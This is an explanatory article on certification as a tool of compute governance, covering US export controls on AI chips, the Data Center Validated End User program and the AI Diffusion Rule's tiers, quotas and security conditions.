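# Certification of AI Hardware and Cloud Providers as a Tool of Compute Governance

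## What it means to certify computing power for AI

Certification of AI hardware and cloud providers is a branch of compute governance, which aims to govern artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") it needs. A government, or a body it trusts, examines a chip, data center, company or country and issues a finding that others act on. For example, the finding may allow a manufacturer to ship its chips or a ministry to buy cloud services. Few of these schemes are called certification. The United States works mainly through export licenses and lists of approved buyers, while Europe usually relies on rules about which cloud services public bodies may use. These schemes make sense only if controlling computing power is a good way to govern AI.

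### Chips, data centers and clouds

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Its H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon and draws up to 700 watts (Nvidia, 2022).

Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the much smaller computation that runs it each time someone uses it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model.

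Clusters of that size need their own buildings. The research group Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, neighboring means less than 10 kilometers apart. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts for its computers alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026.

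A cloud provider owns data centers and rents out their computing power over a network. AI developers rent because building data centers is expensive up front and large operators run them more cheaply (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power this way, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

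Renting complicates the regulator's task, since the firm that buys the chips may not be the one that trains a model on them, and the two may be in different countries. But the cloud provider that rents out the chips can also help the regulator. Heim and colleagues compare the provider to a bank under money-laundering rules, a private company that already knows its customers and can keep records, check identities and refuse service.

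### The case for hardware as a control point

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out what has become the standard case for governing computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can easily copy them, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are scarce physical goods. While one party uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever holds the chip can cut off a user by disconnecting the network or the power.

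Large clusters are also hard to hide. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that an analyst using images with a resolution of 50 centimeters can identify the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large circular fans of cooling towers. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, found mismatches between what companies had announced and what had been built. The method works even without the owner's cooperation. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, combines satellite images, company disclosures, data on the available chips and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

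Satellite images can establish that a large data center exists and roughly how much power it could use, but not which chips are installed. A smaller facility inside an ordinary city building may not be recognizable from above. Finding out who is running what inside requires access to the building or its records, and that need accounts for much of the interest in certification.

Computing power can also be counted, unlike the talent of a research team. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its rated peak, so 10,000 of them would pass the EU threshold in just under six days at that rate. In practice it would take longer, because real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak.

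Finally, very few firms can make the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the supply chain of the four leading American designers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the logic wafers that do the computing and joins them to the memory. Three companies make that memory, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, and all three had effectively sold out by May 2026. China's Huawei shows how hard it is to work around these suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

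### The reply: the grip loosens

Hardware matters only as long as dangerous or valuable AI needs a lot of it, and better algorithms reduce that need every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. If a capability requires 10,000 chips today and the length of the training run stays fixed, it would require about 370 chips after three years at the slow rate, or about three chips after two years at the fast rate.

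The chips also need not be in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the evidence on distributed training, in which machines far apart work on one model and exchange results only occasionally. By 2025, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such run, INTELLECT-1, synchronized its machines once every 38 minutes. These models are small compared with frontier models, and the researchers Ansari cites were unsure whether the technique could keep up with the frontier. A developer could still use it to split a run among several providers, much as a money launderer splits deposits, so that each provider sees only a piece below the reporting threshold.

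Defenders of compute governance have two answers. The first, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is that a more efficient algorithm usually makes large training runs more productive too, so the owner of the biggest cluster also moves ahead. The same paper argues that anyone is unlikely ever to train a model that is powerful for its time on many home computers, which would leave data centers as the place to monitor. The second, from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is that researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage may slow the efficiency gains themselves.

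These answers suit a state that wants to stay ahead of a rival. Such a state can tolerate efficiency gains that help everybody, because its lead in hardware still counts. The answers work poorly if the aim is to keep everyone from reaching some dangerous capability, because the falling price of reaching it eventually defeats the policy. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, concedes that governing compute probably becomes infeasible once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Copying also remains a problem, because a finished model is information and will run on a few chips that no inspector has visited.

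*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-centered governance persists because it suits the existing system of export controls, in which agencies write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure. That seems right as history, and it is a reason not to treat what is easy to count as a measure of danger, though it hardly shows that the count is worthless. Sastry and colleagues themselves say that small specialized models can be dangerous and escape this kind of control. They also warn of lost privacy, leaked commercial secrets and too much power in the hands of whoever runs the controls, and they would exempt small-scale computing for that reason.

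The concentration of manufacturing may not last either. Ansari describes it as a temporary opportunity, because the controls depend on a few firms making the chips and China is investing heavily to end that dependence. Barnett still judges it considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold. So for now, compute governance works best on large clusters and recent hardware, which certification schemes mostly target.

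### How US export controls work

The United States has the most developed export controls on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license based on the item, destination, buyer and intended use. Each controlled item has an entry on a list, and advanced AI chips are under entry 3A090. A seller checks whether the entry requires a license for the destination country and, if so, applies. Officials then grant or refuse the license under BIS's policy for that kind of item and destination.

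The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts export destinations into lettered groups. Group D covers countries of concern, with a numbered column for each type of concern. Column D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The BIS rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first broad controls on AI chips and on chips for Chinese supercomputers, citing China's military modernization as the reason. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the chip entry and named the other product categories that are controlled when they contain such chips. It also extended license requirements well beyond China, to most of Group D, including the Gulf states, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in a D:5 country.

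US jurisdiction extends beyond the US border. An American-made chip remains under BIS rules when its first foreign owner resells it to someone in a third country. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over certain goods made entirely abroad, if US technology or software was used to make them or the factory's equipment. This rule is important for AI chips because TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan. A Malaysian data center buying Taiwanese-made chips may therefore need permission from the US government, and other governments have an interest in the terms of that permission.

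To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is needed because each step has two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' published ratings already count both, so they are multiplied only by the bit length. The calculation is done for each precision the chip supports, and the highest result is used.

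Nvidia rates the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format). This figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the rating by skipping part of the arithmetic when enough of a model's numbers are zero. TPP counts only dense arithmetic, so the relevant figure is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, or about 15,800. The 16-bit rating gives the same TPP, because the chip does half as many operations at twice the bit length. Including the bit length prevents a designer from making a chip look faster or slower by quoting a different precision.

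In October 2023, BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that have high performance for their silicon area. Nvidia's older A100, rated at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 4,992, just high enough to be controlled. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80, which makes it the better chip for many models.

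### From a license to a certificate

An export license determines whether chips may be shipped, but after that they are in a facility someone else controls. Ansari points out that export controls assume the ability to check who uses the chips after the sale, notice diversion through third countries, and prevent a barred company from renting equivalent computing power from a cloud provider. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Certification is one way to get some of that assurance, since it involves examining the recipient beforehand and monitoring it afterwards.

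In this field, certification means a formal finding, by a body others rely on, that a product, site or company meets stated requirements. In national-security schemes, a government nearly always writes those requirements. The assessor may be the same agency, an independent laboratory or auditor, or, in the weakest form, the applicant itself, which signs a declaration. The evidence may be documents, an inspection, a laboratory test of a sample or a report generated by the hardware. Approval brings a benefit, such as access to chips without separate licenses or the right to bid for government contracts, without which few would apply.

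The remaining parts apply after approval, and they show whether a scheme is serious. The certifying body needs a way to learn when a certified company has changed hands or taken on a forbidden customer, such as periodic reports, repeat inspections or continuous monitoring. It also needs the power to withdraw approval, with known grounds and a known procedure. Withdrawal has a limited effect on computing hardware, because a data center that loses its approval to receive chips still has the working chips it already received. By contrast, customers of a cloud service that loses a security certificate can move their data elsewhere.

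Governments have certified ordinary cloud services for years. FedRAMP, for example, covers the security of services that US federal agencies use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Certification and Auditing* lists several recurring problems with these schemes. Governments struggle to audit cloud companies because the people with the expertise are the ones who build and run the systems. Public agencies and private auditors lack a clear division of work, so they assess providers inconsistently. Compliance is costly enough to keep small providers out. Many programs concentrate on cyberattacks and neglect natural disasters, human error and malfunctions. A scheme for AI computing faces all of these problems and must also deal with an adversary that has the resources of a state.

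Certification is easily confused with licenses, technical standards, audits and attestation. A license permits a particular act, while a certificate describes its holder's standing and can cover many transactions. For advanced AI chips, for example, BIS requires each license application to include a purchase order and the total TPP of the goods, and it generally limits the license to the quantity on that order, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. A technical standard is a written requirement, which a company may follow without anyone checking. An audit is the check, which ends in a report, and certification is the decision based on that report. Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. It can serve as evidence for a certificate, but a chip's attestation about its software doesn't show who owns the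 building that houses it.

Governments often mix these categories in practice. When BIS vets a foreign data center in advance and then lets it receive chips without individual licenses, the approval is legally an export authorization but functions as a certificate. A published list of approved companies also functions as a certificate if someone has examined the companies on it, but much less so if a minister simply chose them.

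The finding can concern any of four things:

- A chip: this model stays below a performance limit, or has a required feature such as a means of checking its location.
- A site: the data center at this address meets requirements on matters such as physical security and who may use the machines.
- A company: this operator, with its owners and its internal controls, can be trusted with chips at more than one location.
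- A country: this government's laws and enforcement are good enough that firms on its territory need less individual scrutiny.

The further down that list a scheme operates, the fewer decisions it has to make and the more computing power each one affects. Testing a chip is close to engineering, and two competent laboratories should agree on the result. Making or withdrawing a finding about a country is a diplomatic act, whatever the written criteria. Site approval falls somewhere between. It also raises the other questions, because an inspector who is satisfied with the fences and locks still has to ask who owns the operator and what the host government could order it to do.

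## The US program for pre-approved foreign data centers

The Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS opened in October 2024, effectively certifies sites, though it is not called a certification program. A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company or site that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship listed goods to it without applying for individual licenses. BIS adapted the program from one it already ran for companies in China and India.

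### From factories to data centers

A factory needs machines, chemicals, software and spare parts for as long as it runs. If those goods are on the US control list, its suppliers have to apply for licenses repeatedly to serve the same customer. Under the older VEU program, officials instead examine the customer once. According to an archived BIS page from 2013, *Validated End-User Program*, an exporter can then ship as soon as it receives an order, and the customer can count on getting the goods because there is no license application for officials to refuse.

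These approvals are narrow. The list of validated end users, which has entries dating back to October 2007, gives each company's name, the addresses that may receive goods and the permitted goods. Boeing's composites factory in Tianjin, for example, could receive certain machine tools only if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns.

AI chips created the same problem on a larger scale. After the October 2023 rule, data centers in the Gulf and elsewhere needed licenses for hardware that the US government was often willing to let them have. Operators also usually fill a data center in stages and later replace old equipment, so they buy repeatedly. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), a BIS press release, announced that if operators met strict security requirements up front, US exporters could ship to them under one general authorization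 instead of many licenses.

The data center version applies wherever AI chips need a license, except in D:5 countries such as China. BIS published the full text in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), where it also renamed the older program "General".

| | General VEU | Data Center VEU, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and India | Any country where AI chips need a license, except D:5 |
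| Goods | Items listed for that company | Controlled items that need a license and are necessary for a data center, with exceptions such as military goods |
| Place of use | The company's own facility, or one it effectively controls | The company's own facility at an authorized location |
| Transfers within the country | Possible with BIS authorization | Only between the company's own approved sites |
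| Regular reports by the approved company | None | Twice a year |

The data center version has stricter rules about what happens after delivery, which makes sense because an operator can easily resell AI chips or rent them out to users abroad.

### What an operator must disclose

Either the operator or an exporter that wants to sell to it can apply. The application lists the goods by control-list entry and includes the information in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. One part applies to every VEU candidate. The other applies only to data centers and covers the following:

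- Customers: a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional.
- Links to restricted organizations: any business or corporate relationship with organizations on US government lists, such as the Treasury's sanctions lists or BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods.
- Buildings and staff: the physical and network security at each location, and the rules on which employees may enter the building or log in.
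- Information security: plans for cybersecurity, logging, monitoring, staff vetting and incidents. A cloud provider must also explain how it identifies its customers and controls their access.
- Use of computing power: a "technology control plan" showing how much computing power each type of use requires.
- Network and suppliers: the design of the network, the companies that service it, and the operator's method for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of its supply chain.
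- Export compliance: staff training and the company's compliance program.

Applying is more like undergoing a security audit combined with a background check than filing an ordinary license application. Inspectors can check some answers directly, such as those about door locks or network design. Other answers, such as those about potential customers and the planned use of computing power, are forecasts that may prove wrong even if the operator is honest.

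### How officials decide

The End-User Review Committee decides which candidates to approve. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Commerce chairs it, and other agencies can join where appropriate. The committee's procedures, which appear in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, require a unanimous vote to approve a candidate but only a majority to remove one, which is three votes if the four departments vote alone.

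The committee considers the applicant's record on export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent diversion and misuse. Members also consider whether officials should inspect the site before the vote. The applicant must also agree to later inspections.

The committee then looks at the host country, including its export controls and whether its government has assured the United States that the technology will be used safely and securely. BIS was not entirely consistent about these assurances. It wrote in the rule that an applicant's government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments, but said in the press release only that the program "may include" government assurances. Either way, approval of a site depends partly on a judgment about its country, so an operator with excellent security can be denied approval because of a diplomatic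 problem it cannot fix.

If the committee approves, BIS sends the operator a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions, which vary with the risk. Examples of conditions in the Federal Register include keeping out anyone who works for an organization on the Entity List, and not providing computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". BIS could therefore use this program to restrict remote access to chips two years before it wrote a general rule on the subject, but only for operators that had volunteered.

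BIS then adds the site to the list of validated end users in its regulations. The list shows outsiders the company, the goods and the location, but not the conditions of the approval. Before the first shipment, the exporter must get the operator to certify how it will use the goods and comply with the program. The exporter must also tell the operator in writing which goods it is sending under the authorization.

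After that, the operator reports to BIS every January and July. Each report lists the equipment the operator has received, when it arrived and who took delivery. It also covers how the operator is using its computing power, who its current customers are and what each one does with the machines. BIS can review the records on site. The operator must promptly report any change to an important fact in its application.

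BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the main regulation as it stood in November 2024, sets no expiry date for an approval. BIS relies on the reports and inspections instead of making operators requalify. But the conditions on a piece of equipment end if it stops needing a license for that location, for example because the US government relaxed its controls on an older chip.

Applying carries little legal risk, because a rejected operator faces no new license requirement and can still receive chips under ordinary licenses. But the availability of ordinary licenses also weakens the incentive to apply, since an operator that can get large ones has less reason to accept inspections and hand over its customer list.

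### Approvals and the program's current status

BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications. The evidence suggests that it never approved a data center, but this is not certain. The list published with the rule labels the approvals of companies such as AMD, Applied Materials and Intel "General", as one would expect on the program's first day. BIS promised to name each approved data center in the regulations, so later approvals should have attracted some notice. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports removals from the VEU program over those 18 months but no additions. However, it covers only selected events, so it may have omitted an approval.

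The program's legal status is also uncertain. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule split the data center program into "universal" and "national" versions. In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in place. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the VEU list, the application requirements and guidelines for data centers. Those guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, were written for the universal and national versions.

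BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Neither the summary nor the list of main changes in the new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions the data center program. The rule does amend Part 748 of the regulations, which contains the program. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes "most" of the Diffusion Rule and keeps some provisions. These descriptions leave open whether the October 2024 version is back in force, parts of the January 2025 version survive, or the program has ended.

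The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter or other party making the transfer files certain reports. Under the October 2024 text, the program covers every country outside D:5 where AI chips need a license, so it would now extend to those five countries. A locally owned data center in Malaysia, for example, would have a new reason to apply.

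### Losing approval: three factories in China

For both the older program and data centers, a single sentence in the main regulation allows a VEU authorization to be revised, suspended or revoked, in whole or in part. The sentence lists no grounds, and BIS doesn't have to find that the company broke a rule.

BIS used this power in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, to remove three chip factories belonging to Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK Hynix Semiconductor (China) from the list. The removal took effect on December 31, giving the companies 120 days' notice. It was the second round of removals in about a year. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that BIS removed three other companies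 in the same December 2024 rule that added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

The 2025 removals look like a change of policy rather than a punishment. Miller & Chevalier describe them with other policy decisions on chips and AI, separately from cases where BIS penalized companies for violations. They also write that the government was increasingly using export controls as a tool of foreign policy, and not mainly for national security. If that is right, a company can lose its approval because relations between two governments have changed, even if it has followed every condition.

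Losing VEU status returned the three factories to ordinary licensing rather than banning exports to them. The companies therefore lost the main benefit that BIS had advertised in 2013, which was not having to wonder whether a license would be granted. The change also came at a time when BIS had become slower at processing license applications, according to Miller & Chevalier.

The regulation exempts certain validated end users (VEUs) in China from restrictions on advanced chip production there. If one of these companies loses its VEU status, it could lose that exemption as well as face extra paperwork.

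A data center operator would face a similar problem. It could keep running its existing chips, but its expansion plans might depend on deliveries several years away. Lenders and customers would have to consider that BIS could withdraw the approval on a few months' notice or less, since the sentence on revocation sets no minimum notice period.

### Does vetting once work?

The program is much more useful to an operator that buys chips often than to one that buys them all in one order. An ordinary license for AI chips generally covers one purchase order, so a company that expands every few months needs a series of licenses. A single approval under the program could replace them all. It could also cover later generations of chips, because BIS approves goods by control-list entry rather than by model.

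The US government also benefits, because the operator commits to regular reports and inspections covering the whole site, and officials can examine the site's security before the chips arrive. BIS can attach conditions to ordinary licenses too, but only one transaction at a time.

All of this depends on the review being reasonably quick, but its design tends to slow it down. Four departments have to agree, a foreign government has to provide assurances, and officials may want to visit the site. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, reported that BIS would approve operators only after a "thorough" review. A long review can still be worthwhile if it replaces many short ones, but an operator in a fast-moving industry may prefer to apply for its first license now rather than wait for that benefit.

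Unstable rules probably did more damage than slow review, because an operator has little reason to go through a demanding examination if the requirements may change before it finishes. BIS invited applications while it was still preparing further regulations and guidance for the program. The Diffusion Rule changed the requirements in January 2025, 15 weeks after the program opened, and BIS disowned the rule in May, which left the requirements uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury writes that the policy of non-enforcement left companies to judge the legal risk themselves.

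The customer list is a more lasting difficulty. An applicant has to give the US government the names of its customers, including some it only hopes to win, and later describe how each current customer uses its machines. Those customers may include banks, hospitals or the host country's own ministries. Many operators also compete with American cloud companies and may not want to give the US government such a list. US officials could also end up knowing more about who uses the host country's computing power than its own regulators do.

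BIS has a serious reason to ask about customers, because shipping records can show that chips reached the right building but not whether a Chinese military supplier is renting them. Without customer information, approval would be little more than a check on the building and its owner.

The exception for operators whose national law forbids disclosure doesn't resolve this conflict. If the committee accepts the exception, it may approve a site without knowing who will use it, but refusing would exclude operators in countries with strict confidentiality laws. A better compromise would be to require details only about customers that rent large amounts of computing power, since a small customer cannot train a frontier model. The 2024 rule has no such threshold, although it requires the information in the twice-yearly reports only "as appropriate", which gives BIS some discretion to ask for less.

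Finally, the program depends heavily on BIS, which receives the applications, chairs the committee, collects the reports and maintains the list. Ten approved operators would send it only 20 reports a year, which is manageable, but checking the reports is harder. An operator describes its own customers and their work, and a barred company could rent chips through a front company whose paperwork looks legitimate. To catch this, BIS would need people who can interpret network logs and investigate ownership, and the Carnegie Endowment found that governments running ordinary cloud certification struggle to find such experts. The rule requires inspections "as necessary" but sets no minimum number.

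BIS gave little indication that it expected much extra work. It counted the ten applications under an existing paperwork estimate that allows an average of 29.4 minutes per submission. That average covers many kinds of license and classification requests, and a data center application with security plans for every site would take far longer to prepare and read.

BIS has since had considerable staff turnover and a long government shutdown, according to Miller & Chevalier. Its budget for enforcing export controls and protecting sensitive technology rose by $44 million in fiscal year 2026, and it has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. It has been hiring mainly agents and overseas officers, who could inspect approved data centers but would do little to speed up a committee in which every department has a veto.

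## The AI Diffusion Rule: certifying companies for the whole world

In January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, BIS made its data center program part of a worldwide licensing system. The 2024 version was weak because an operator that could get large ordinary licenses had little reason to show the US government its customer list. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, capped ordinary licenses in most countries and let certified companies exceed the cap. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but BIS abandoned it on May 13, so the system never operated as designed. The rule is still useful to study because BIS had to quantify how much computing power it would trust each kind of company with.

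### Three tiers of countries

The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. BIS then relaxed the requirement for some destinations, which produced three tiers of countries.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries except Iceland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company with its headquarters and its data center in these countries could buy chips without a license. It had to sign a one-time promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

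The bottom tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, where the existing near-ban stayed in place.

All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil, were in the middle group. A buyer there could get chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS would normally approve licenses for larger orders until the country had received a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. After that it would refuse them. BIS could up to double a country's cap if its government gave the United States security assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the doubled cap as up to 100,000 of the advanced chips of the day, and listed export controls, clean energy and technology security as the areas where governments would have to align with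 the United States.

According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a buyer's options depended on both where it was headquartered and where the chips would be. For example, a German company could equip a data center in Frankfurt without a license, but a Polish company building one next door could not use the same exemption.

BIS also controlled finished models for the first time. It required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Published weights were exempt. A certified company would have needed BIS's permission to train such a model in a middle-tier country, or to rent chips anywhere to a middle-tier customer for that purpose. It could still have sold middle-tier customers access to finished models and rented them chips to run models.

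### Universal and national authorization

BIS split the data center validated end user program into two categories. Universal validated end users could build in almost any country under one approval, while national validated end users needed a separate approval for each country.

| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies from the top tier | Companies from anywhere except D:5 and Macau |
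| Where they could build | Anywhere except D:5 and Macau | One named country per approval |
| Limit on chips | A share of the company's own fleet | A fixed quota per company and country |
| Time for BIS to decide | 30 days from a complete application | No deadline |
| Conditions beyond the standard list | None | Possible, depending on the country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required when applying and twice a year |

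The universal version dealt with slow review and the customer list, two complaints an operator could have made about the 2024 program, but only for companies from the top tier. Those companies still had to tell BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center, six times the length of the review.

BIS was again unclear about what it wanted from host governments. Under the main regulation, the United States "may" seek assurances before granting a national authorization, but under the guidelines, a company was eligible only if its government already had an arrangement with Washington. If either side later cancelled the arrangement, national holders in that country could lose their status, and universal holders could lose the right to operate there.

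The chips' owner had to apply for authorization. If another company operated the chips, it needed its own authorization, so a local landlord or investor couldn't obtain chips by hiring a certified operator. *New BIS License Types*, a government notice to exporters, announced filing codes for shipments to holders of universal (C76) and national (C77) authorizations, which shows that the government had begun to prepare its export systems.

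### A worked example

A universal holder could place at most 25% of its total AI computing power in the middle tier, and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country. An American holder also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The total included chips belonging to parent companies and subsidiaries.

Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of one million H100s and wanted to build in Poland. Under the universal authorization, it could place up to 70,000 there and up to 250,000 across the middle tier, for example by filling its limit in three countries and putting 40,000 in a fourth. At least 500,000 would have to stay in the United States. Once the company reached the 25% limit, it would have to add three chips in the top tier for every further chip it placed outside that tier.

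For the national authorization, BIS instead set quotas in TPP that rose every quarter until 2027. BIS appears to have calculated them from round numbers of H100s, because each quota is a multiple of 10,000 times 15,825, which is almost exactly the TPP of one H100.

| Period | National quota per company and country (TPP) | In H100s | Fleet at which the universal 7% limit would equal the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
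| 2025, first quarter | 633 million | 40,000 | 570,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 million | 80,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 million | 120,000 | 1.7 million |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,273 million | 270,000 | 3.9 million |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 4.6 million |

BIS opened the national authorization to top-tier companies too, "with certain limitations". If our company had qualified, it could have placed 70,000 chips in Poland under the universal authorization in early 2025, against 40,000 under the national one. From the third quarter the national authorization would have allowed more, and by 2027 over four times as many. So for all but the largest fleets, universal status was attractive because it let a company build quickly in many countries, rather than because it allowed one very large site.

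The quotas also show how strongly BIS was pushing companies toward certification. By the second quarter of 2025, a single national holder could have had 60,000 H100s in a country, while all buyers there using ordinary licenses would have shared 50,000 over three years. National quotas didn't count against the country cap, and several companies could hold them in the same country.

BIS chose the quotas to keep each national holder about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models. To do this, BIS had to forecast cluster sizes up to three years ahead, and its forecast now looks low. Epoch AI puts the largest known data center in 2026 at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while the quota for the end of that year was 270,000. The comparison is rough because a company need not use a whole data center for one training run, but a national holder would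 probably have been further behind than BIS intended. The universal limits would have become outdated more slowly, because they were percentages of a company's fleet and would have grown with it.

### What a certified company had to do

Both kinds of holder had to meet the 19 conditions in BIS's Supplement No. 10 to Part 748. BIS took most of the requirements for building and network security from existing American standards, especially FedRAMP.

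FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets security requirements for the cloud services that US agencies buy. The Department of Defense's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, for example, includes these requirements in the minimum for the department's own purchases. FedRAMP takes its security measures and their names from NIST 800-53, a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then fills in settings and adds requirements of its own. For instance, NIST tells organizations to scan their systems for weaknesses at an interval they choose, and FedRAMP specifies the interval. The strictest level, FedRAMP High, is for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm.

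A certified data center had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine more measures from the NIST catalog, including guards on duty at all times and tests in which people try to break into the building. An outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already completed a FedRAMP High certification of a cloud provider. This improved on the 2024 program, in which BIS relied on operators' own reports and whatever inspections its staff could carry out. It also meant that a data center in Jakarta with no US government customers would need an assessor accredited by a US government program.

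FedRAMP protects a customer's data against intruders. It was not designed to find out whether the owner or the customers of a data center are themselves a danger to the United States, so BIS added conditions for that purpose:

- Ownership: the company had to be free of Chinese or other D:5 control or influence, judged partly by the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. It had to report almost any D:5 shareholding or loan. The exception was for small investments in companies traded mainly on top-tier stock exchanges, up to 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.
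- Military ties: the company, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties to military or military-intelligence users covered by the US restrictions. Joint research counted as a tie.
- Investment: the company had to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology, even if it was not American.
- Equipment: the company had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment made by D:5 companies such as Huawei.
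- Staff: nobody who had worked for a D:5 government, military or intelligence service could enter the data center unescorted. People who had worked for D:5 companies needed extra vetting.
- Chips: the company had to guard shipments in transit, plan against seizure, detect tampering and report every half-year how many chips it had at each site. National holders also had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country.

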